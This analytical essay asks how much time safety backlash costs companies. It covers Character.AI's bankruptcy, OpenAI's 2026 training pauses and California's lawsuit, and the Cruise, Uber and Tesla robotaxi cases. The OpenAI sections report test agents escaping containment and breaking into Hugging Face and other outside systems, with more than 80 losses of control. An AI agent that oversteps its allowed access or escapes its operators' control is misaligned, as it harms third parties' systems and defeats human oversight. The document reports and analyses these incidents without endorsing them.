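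The operational problems were enough to sink it. Adams's account of the company's finances, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), gives these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million, or about $2.5 million a month |
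| Highest revenue in any month | $5.3 million |
| Loss in August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million a month |

Computing alone cost more than the company had ever earned in a month. Even at its peak monthly revenue and with no legal bills, it would have lost about $4 million a month after paying for computing and staff. The same figures give a rough upper limit on its legal costs. If its August revenue matched that peak and its other spending was typical of the year, legal fees and all other costs apart from computing and staff came to at most about $5 million a month.

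*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.ai described its legal costs as enormous but its business as unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may also have discouraged investors who might have covered the losses for longer, a harm that wouldn't appear in the accounts. Many employees left because they doubted that the company would survive. But customers were still willing to pay for companion apps, which took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026).

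Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. At its bankruptcy auction in December 2026, a buyer called Smirks and Pangs offered just over $32 million for the app, brand and models, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

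State officials also influenced the terms of the sale. Oregon obtained an independent monitor to review what would happen to users' data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general objected that the company was selling the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Eight days later, the company said the buyer would not receive any accounts belonging to under-18s.

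### Does the same lawsuit weigh more on a small company?

Lawsuits cost Character.AI far more than OpenAI relative to revenue. The real figures are confidential, but if a case cost $10 million in legal fees and settlement, that would equal about eight weeks of Character.AI's revenue, even at its peak. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, would bring in the same amount in about seven hours. OpenAI would need some 200 times as many lawsuits as Character.AI to lose the same share of its revenue, and it has roughly four times as many.

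OpenAI can also raise money to cover its losses, which Character.AI could not do. A few dozen cases at $10 million each would cost it several hundred million dollars, or a few per cent of its 2025 revenue. A large punitive award, penalties in nine states, or a rapid increase in cases could cost much more. Such an increase is possible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Character Technologies may also be unable to pay any damages courts award against it. It listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million (KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*), so the sale may not raise enough to pay everyone it owes. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and lenders whose loans are secured on its assets are normally paid before people with unresolved injury claims.

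The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so plaintiffs have good reason to sue Google and the founders as well. Garcia accused Shazeer and De Freitas of leaving Google to escape its caution. They returned to Google before she sued, and Shazeer went on to help lead Gemini, its main family of AI models.

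## How much time did OpenAI lose after its agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026?

A security failure in 2026 interrupted training at OpenAI, whereas the lawsuits over chatbots have not visibly delayed a model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI twice stopped part of its most advanced training. It then held back a new model, and California sued the company in November.

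OpenAI wrote in August that tightening security in its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't say how many days it had lost, but the published dates allow a rough estimate.

### The delays

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or slowed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Other research; some of the halted work soon restarted |
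| Two weeks, probably from late July | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Other research and work on products |
| On hold by 18 August, with no announced end | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs |
| 7 August to 3 September | Development and release of Astra | Astra work that met new security rules |
| 20 or 25 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Existing products |
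| From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November |

The start of the two-week pause is uncertain. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about when its slowdown began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first halt in July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. If so, the pause ended between 4 and 14 August and would have overlapped with the halt to other research, and perhaps with the first week of the Astra slowdown.

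The largest RL run may have lost the most time. OpenAI said on 18 August that the run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI resumed RL training of its frontier models on 1 October, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* does not say whether that included the largest run. If that run waited until 1 October, it spent at least 44 days on hold. The delay to its schedule could be shorter or longer, because OpenAI has not published the run's planned start date.

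It is easier to put an upper limit on Astra's delay. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a restricted group of organisations on 3 September (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Business customers and subscribers to the most expensive plans began to get it a day later (Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). The August decision therefore delayed the release by at most 27 days, and probably by less, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing. Counted from 21 July, the delay was at most 44 days.

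OpenAI had probably done most of GPT-6 Astra's training before the break-in. When Sam Altman announced the RL pause, he said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Astra's quick release is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI lost little time to the pause.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to another security failure, on 20 September. OpenAI announced the halt on the 25th and resumed on 1 October, so training stopped for 6 to 11 days.

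During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers waited two to six weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October the release had been planned for. They got GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which may be better than the model they missed.

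### How much time in total?

Adding up the rows of the table would count the same weeks several times. OpenAI had some frontier work on hold for most of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October, but it stopped RL training of its leading models altogether for only 20 to 25 of them.

The rest of the lost time depends on how much the partial restrictions slowed research, and the two speeds used here are guesses. If research ran at 80% of its normal speed on the remaining days, OpenAI lost about another 10 days, for a total of between four and five weeks. At half speed, the total would be nearly seven weeks.

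The total could also be three weeks or less. RL is only one stage of training, and OpenAI didn't announce a halt to *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Researchers can also prepare the next training run during a pause. However, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources from frontier training to safety, which would have slowed other work even without a formal pause.

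Three to seven weeks seems a reasonable estimate of the time OpenAI lost on its main line of models. This is a delay in development, unlike the losses of market access in Italy and Indonesia, and it is larger than anything regulators have visibly caused in the other cases.

The financial cost is harder to judge. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Investors gave the press figures showing that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so even $15 million was about five hours' revenue. Idle researchers and chips could have cost far more. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $12.3 billion on top of the revenue it spent, which works out to spending of about $1.5 billion a week. If the pauses wasted a tenth of that for three weeks,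 they cost about $440 million.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI ordered all of these halts itself. No court or regulator required any of them, and the company has given more than one reason.

OpenAI halted research in July in direct response to the break-in. Its statement says it acted "immediately following" the incident. At a security conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

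Astra's slowdown had a separate cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy first published in 2023, required it to slow a model's development if the model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out these abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

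A company can drop its own policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards. OpenAI kept to its framework in August, though it was already rewriting it. Ignoring its own rule about hacking would have been much harder to explain after the break-in.

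The reasons for the two-week RL pause are less clear. OpenAI cited the break-in and Astra. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The company presents the safeguards in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) as part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve.

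The dates suggest that the pause was more closely connected to the break-in. It was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be critical. The formal finding therefore can't have triggered the pause, though early test results may already have worried the company.

Fear of liability could have influenced OpenAI, though there is no public evidence of it. California announced its formal investigation in September (Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*), after the first pause had ended. The state served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the second pause was under way. But in July OpenAI's lawyers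 could have foreseen a lawsuit, and Florida was already suing the company over ChatGPT.

Members of Congress were also demanding measures against such incidents, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. But the White House wasn't asking OpenAI to stop. One of its officials said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra, and President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

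OpenAI may have considered how the federal government would react when it decided how publicly to present the second pause. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, and four days before AI executives were due to meet Trump. The failure of 20 September is still enough to explain the pause itself.

Pressure from OpenAI's own staff may have mattered more. Several people who led safety or ethics work had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if there had been no pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so losing them could delay a developer more than a two-week halt would. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised.

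Some people online, in comments that 刘 reported, suspected that a lab could cite safety to explain away a disappointing training run, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. GPT-6 Astra's strong results make this unlikely in its case, but nobody outside the company has the evidence to rule it out for the largest RL run. But OpenAI had good commercial reasons to hurry, since it was preparing to list on the stock market and some investors were unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

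Governments and courts therefore account for little of the lost time. Both halts to RL training came shortly after security failures, and a written company policy required the Astra slowdown. If backlash had any effect before October, it was because OpenAI expected it and wanted to avoid it.

### What does California want?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, more than six weeks after the company resumed frontier training. The 31-page complaint makes two main claims, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) and Boone.

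One of the California Attorney General's claims is that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Governments have traditionally used this law against problems such as polluted rivers. The Attorney General argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. The state's concerns include the safety of power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

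Under this claim, the state can act before a disaster happens, but it has to show that the danger is substantial. Hugging Face was only one company, and most of the harm California describes has not occurred. The state's case is stronger if it can show that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which had reached an Australian Medicare data portal.

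The other claim is deception under the Unfair Competition Law, a state consumer protection law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

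This could be the easier claim to prove, because the court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. California says OpenAI has so far withheld many of those records and answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges have a lot of freedom in how they count violations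 and can award less than the maximum.

OpenAI's main public argument is that every major lab has the same problem. It also points out that since July it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and set up a system for disclosing incidents. A problem that every lab shares may still be avoidable. Careless testing by all the leading labs wouldn't make the practice lawful, but it would make it harder to argue that OpenAI fell below industry standards.

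No ruling or other major step in the case had been reported by early December, which is unsurprising because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

Public nuisance cases can also take almost two decades. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and other California local governments later joined the case. In 2014, a judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. At that pace, a case filed against OpenAI in 2026 would end in 2045. Even a case ten times faster would take almost two years, during which OpenAI could replace its current models several times.

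### Why an injunction could cost more time than a fine

A $1 billion fine would equal less than five days of OpenAI's total spending at its mid-2026 rate, and the company could pay it while continuing to train models.

An injunction might stop training. California has asked for changes to OpenAI's practices but hasn't publicly demanded a general halt, so the effect would depend on the injunction's wording. Requiring OpenAI to report every incident would mostly create paperwork. If the order instead barred the company from testing its strongest models until an outside expert had approved its security, it would cause a delay that OpenAI couldn't pay to avoid.

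Such an order would also take away OpenAI's control over when to restart training. Its second pause ended after at most 11 days because OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. If a judge had required a clean inspection before training could resume, the pause could have lasted another three weeks, plus however long the repairs took.

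Unlike a new law or an industry-wide agreement, an injunction would apply to OpenAI and leave its rivals free to continue, so OpenAI would fall behind them by almost the full length of any delay.

The obstacle is getting an injunction soon enough. California could ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, but as of early December there was no report that it had. The attorney general would have some help from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 California Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, if a public body will probably win its case under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

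OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards may make an injunction less likely. Courts use injunctions mainly to prevent future harm, so a defendant can argue that it has already fixed the problem. California has prepared for that argument. Its complaint cites failures that OpenAI reported in October, after strengthening its safeguards. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could also support the claim that the problem isn't fixed. If the pauses help OpenAI avoid a court-ordered halt, some of the time it lost will have prevented a later delay.

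### Did OpenAI's rivals stop too?

OpenAI is right that other labs had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. In a separate series of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, only two of them by OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

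| Developer | Break-ins it disclosed or confirmed | Reported halt to training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four other services in July, with more cases later | Two weeks in the summer, then 6 to 11 days in September |
| Anthropic | Several outside systems | Several weeks in the summer |
| Google | Three companies | None |
| Meta | One company | None |

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. But Fortune reported that Anthropic halted some training for several weeks that summer. The two accounts can both be true if the halt was over by mid-August, or if it affected models that the statement did not cover.

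If Anthropic lost three weeks, OpenAI lost between zero and four weeks relative to Anthropic, its closest rival. Relative to Google and Meta, it lost three to seven weeks, unless they also paused without saying so. These companies have little reason to announce a pause, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they didn't.

The number of incidents each lab reported is not a reliable guide to which was the most careless, because OpenAI searched its records after July and told California about more than 80 cases, while another company might have had as many and not looked. But the attack on Hugging Face does stand out for its scale. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and in late September Altman called it "the most severe event we've seen".

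OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite the delays. It had already fallen behind commercially before the break-in, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. By early September, Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals, but the pauses explain little of a gap that had built up over months.

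GPT-6 Astra then put OpenAI at or near the front. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). By 17 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

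OpenAI might have ranked first in November if it had trained without interruption since July. Leading models can be so close that a few weeks of work changes their order, but Anthropic also lost weeks that summer, and the next release can change a ranking. The largest RL run may eventually provide better evidence. Its delay may prove to be the longest, but any model that depends on it had probably not come out by November, so the rankings so far don't reflect that delay.

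## Has a safety failure ever put a company out of a technology race?

OpenAI resumed frontier training within weeks of each of its pauses in 2026. But two self-driving car developers, General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, each stopped driving on public roads after one of their cars hit a pedestrian, and both later left the race. The backlash was probably a main cause of Cruise's exit, though the case is weaker for Uber.

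### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise ran driverless taxis (*robotaxis*) in San Francisco, where it began carrying passengers in 2021 and charging them in 2022. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) let it expand. The commission gave similar permission that day to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, so the two rivals had much the same rights in the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had the company halve its fleet there.

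On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. It concluded that neither the car nor a reasonable human driver could easily have avoided hitting her. The dragging was a failure of Cruise's software, and an attentive human would have stopped to see what had happened. The car's sensors had lost track of the woman just before the impact, so the software recorded a collision from the side and responded by pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't recognise this because of an error in its map.

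More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before the company briefed state and federal officials. Staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They showed journalists a clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

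| Authority | When Cruise disclosed the dragging | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Sent the full video on 13 October | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | Sent the video on 3 October, but left the dragging out of its written reports until 3 November | $1.5 million, September 2024 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Sent the video on 19 October | $112,500, June 2024 |
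| Federal prosecutors | Did not apply | $500,000, November 2024 |

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the investigation report, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that the firm worked for both Cruise and GM, and that its report revealed nothing about GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This admission carries more weight than the law firm's finding because Cruise made it against its own interest. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise met certain conditions.

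The California DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash and didn't have to go to court to do it. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. The grounds it gave for the suspension included the danger of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of their safety. Cruise could still test in California with a human safety driver.

The order applied only in California, but three days later Cruise voluntarily halted its driverless cars in every state. In November the company extended the pause to cars with safety drivers. It also recalled 950 cars to install software that would have kept them still after such a collision.

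The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's spending. The commission charged Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024), and all three fines together came to $2.1 million. Cruise's expenses in 2023 were about $3.3 billion, according to figures from GM, so the fines equalled less than six hours of spending. Adding the $8 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman (SFist, 2024) raises the total to just over a day's spending. Losing its permits did far more damage. In June 2024, the commission was still suspending Cruise's right to carry passengers and gave no date for restoring it, NBC Bay Area reported.

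### Why GM stopped paying

Cruise was in a weak financial position when it lost the permits. It had lost more than $8 billion since 2017, including $728 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Just Auto. It had enough cash for nine months, and Honda, a major investor, did not plan to contribute more.

Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned as chief executive in November. In December the company dismissed nine other executives. It also cut 900 jobs, a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2023). GM then reduced its planned 2024 spending on Cruise by about $1 billion (Crowe, 2024, *Cruise and Motional backers slash robotaxi funding*).

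GM initially kept funding Cruise, giving it another $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise returned to the roads of Dallas and Houston with safety drivers (Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*). SupplyChainBrain reports that Cruise planned to remove those drivers in Houston at the end of December, which would have ended a 14-month gap in its driverless service. But on 10 December, GM surprised Cruise's employees by announcing that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the engineers to driver assistance for ordinary cars.

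In its announcement, GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and didn't mention the crash. Cost is a credible explanation. Since 2016 Cruise had run up over $10 billion in operating losses and earned less than $500 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal, because Ford didn't expect it to make a profit for years. GM was also retreating from other expensive projects in late 2024. CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* notes that the company had scaled back its plans for electric cars and sold its stake in a battery plant.

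But GM had put up with losses for seven years, and in 2023 its chief executive, Mary Barra, still thought Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. After the crash, Cruise cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024 and brought in very little. The competition that GM complained about came mainly from Waymo (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). Waymo expanded during the months when Cruise's driverless cars were off the road, so the crash was partly responsible for the competition that GM gave as a reason for leaving. The crash probably brought GM's exit forward, perhaps by years, though GM might have lost patience eventually, as Ford did.

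Cruise gained very little from its silence. Even if the DMV would have suspended its permits as soon as it heard the whole story, keeping quiet gained Cruise only three weeks of driverless operation in California. Cruise then lost more than 13 months of driverless operation everywhere, and eventually the whole business. The DMV also objected to the cars' safety, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been frank, but Cruise would then have had a better chance of an early return.

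### Where Waymo is now

Because Waymo kept its permits, nearly all of Cruise's delay put it further behind Waymo. When GM gave up, Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California, although its cars now drive almost half their miles empty (Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

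Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it recently borrowed $5 billion to expand. The debt and the empty miles suggest that GM was right to expect a robotaxi business to need much more money. Alphabet was willing to keep funding Waymo, which now leads the American market that Cruise had hoped to win.

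### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 39 miles per hour, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

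The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all of these faults to an inadequate safety culture. Uber appears to have cut corners by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier, and by using software that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that public oversight was limited.

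Uber stopped all its road tests immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, after nine months without road tests. It restarted on a much smaller scale, with two people in each car.

In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in exchange for shares, and invested $400 million in the buyer. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust after the crash, but also that it sold the unit while trying to become profitable. The timing favours the financial explanation. In April 2019, 13 months after Herzberg's death, Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so they evidently thought it could still succeed. The pandemic hit Uber's taxi business in 2020, and the company shed several expensive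 projects. Uber lost time because of the crash that it could have used to get closer to a working product before the money ran short, but there is no good evidence that the crash forced the sale.

### Why Tesla kept going

Tesla has also faced repeated safety investigations, and it is still in the race. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining its Full Self-Driving software, which a human must supervise, after four crashes in poor visibility. One killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a death involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. That was more than 100 times Cruise's fines, yet Tesla continued to sell both systems.

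In September 2026, Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas. The car has no steering wheel or brake pedal (NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*, 2026). A day later, NHTSA said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, 2026). The agency is reviewing how Tesla certified the car (Holt, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*, 2026). In October, it was also considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. It estimated that about 1,000 Tesla vehicles were affected, roughly a quarter of the number in Waymo's fleet (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). Tesla is well behind Waymo, but no public evidence shows that the investigations are the reason.

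American law helps explain why Tesla survived. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. The agency can order a recall, but it could not suspend a permit for Full Self-Driving because it had never issued one. Tesla could also argue that the human behind the wheel was responsible for a crash. Its customers kept driving and supplying data during the investigations, so development could continue. Profits from selling cars paid for the work, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not want to stop.

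### When does backlash remove a competitor?

| Condition | Cruise | Uber | Tesla | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can withdraw a permit quickly | Yes | Yes, in Arizona | Not for Full Self-Driving | Generally not for training |
| The victim is identifiable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The regulator has lost trust in the company | Yes | Yes, in Arizona | Unclear | Possible, but no agency licenses training |
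| Testing has to take place in public | Yes | Yes | Yes, but customers do much of the driving | Mostly not |
| The owner is willing to stop paying | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the developer |

Three companies are too few to prove that any one condition is necessary, but Tesla's record shows that an identifiable victim isn't enough to put a company out of the race, even when a jury awards a large sum.

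The permit made the biggest difference to Cruise because it put the burden on the company, which had to stay off the road until it satisfied the DMV. When a state sues an AI developer, the burden is on the state, and the developer can keep training until a judge is persuaded to stop it. Frontier developers in the United States generally don't need a permit to train a model, even under California's SB 53, though the government can still take a finished model off the market, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

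AI systems do have identifiable victims, including the teenagers whose families sued Character.AI and OpenAI, but the evidence is harder to interpret than it was for Cruise. A video showed what Cruise's car had done, and engineers could explain it almost second by second, while lawyers can argue for years about how far a chatbot contributed to a suicide. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company, and the public is less likely to sympathize with a company than with a woman trapped under a car.

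AI developers could lose a regulator's trust as Cruise did. The DMV relied on Cruise's account of the crash, and outsiders depend even more heavily on an AI company's account of what happened inside its systems. California already accuses OpenAI of withholding records. But a regulator that stops believing an AI developer can't suspend the developer's right to train models.

Robotaxi companies also have to make their mistakes in public. Simulators and private tracks help, but they can't finish a taxi service without driving on city streets, where passers-by and firefighters will see a crash. AI training takes place in data centres, and the public may never hear about a failure there. The attack on Hugging Face showed that tests can escape into the outside world, but OpenAI could still cut its training systems off from the internet and carry on, whereas Cruise couldn't develop a taxi service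 off the road.

The last condition, an owner who stops paying, could apply to AI without any change in the law. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was about 17 times what Cruise lost in the quarter before its crash. OpenAI is in a much stronger position because it has billions of dollars in revenue, while Cruise had only $102 million in 2023. But OpenAI also needs investors to keep covering its losses, and a bad enough scandal could frighten them away. Google and Meta are less exposed because they can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, as Alphabet does for Waymo. The developer most like Cruise would be a smaller one with little revenue, a few months of cash and a single main backer.

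## Does the backlash fall on the careless developer or on everyone?

California suspended Cruise's permits but not Waymo's, so nearly all of the delay fell on Cruise, which had misled its regulators. Governments have often responded to AI failures more broadly, with laws and commitments that cover a whole industry. These measures may make AI safer, but they reduce a careless developer's lead only if they slow that developer more than its rivals.

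### How a general rule can cause a relative delay

Suppose a careless developer tests each new model for three weeks and a careful rival tests for eight. After an accident, the government sets a rule for all later models.

| New rule | Delay per model, careless developer | Delay per model, careful developer | Relative delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 weeks of testing | 3 weeks | None | 3 weeks |
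| At least 8 weeks of testing | 5 weeks | None | 5 weeks |
| At least 12 weeks of testing | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| A 4-week official review after testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | None |

A minimum standard slows only the careless developer, as long as it requires no more than the careful one already does. Any requirement beyond that slows both equally. A procedure new to both companies, such as waiting for official approval, leaves the gap between them unchanged. None of these rules takes away the five weeks the careless developer gained on the model that caused the accident.

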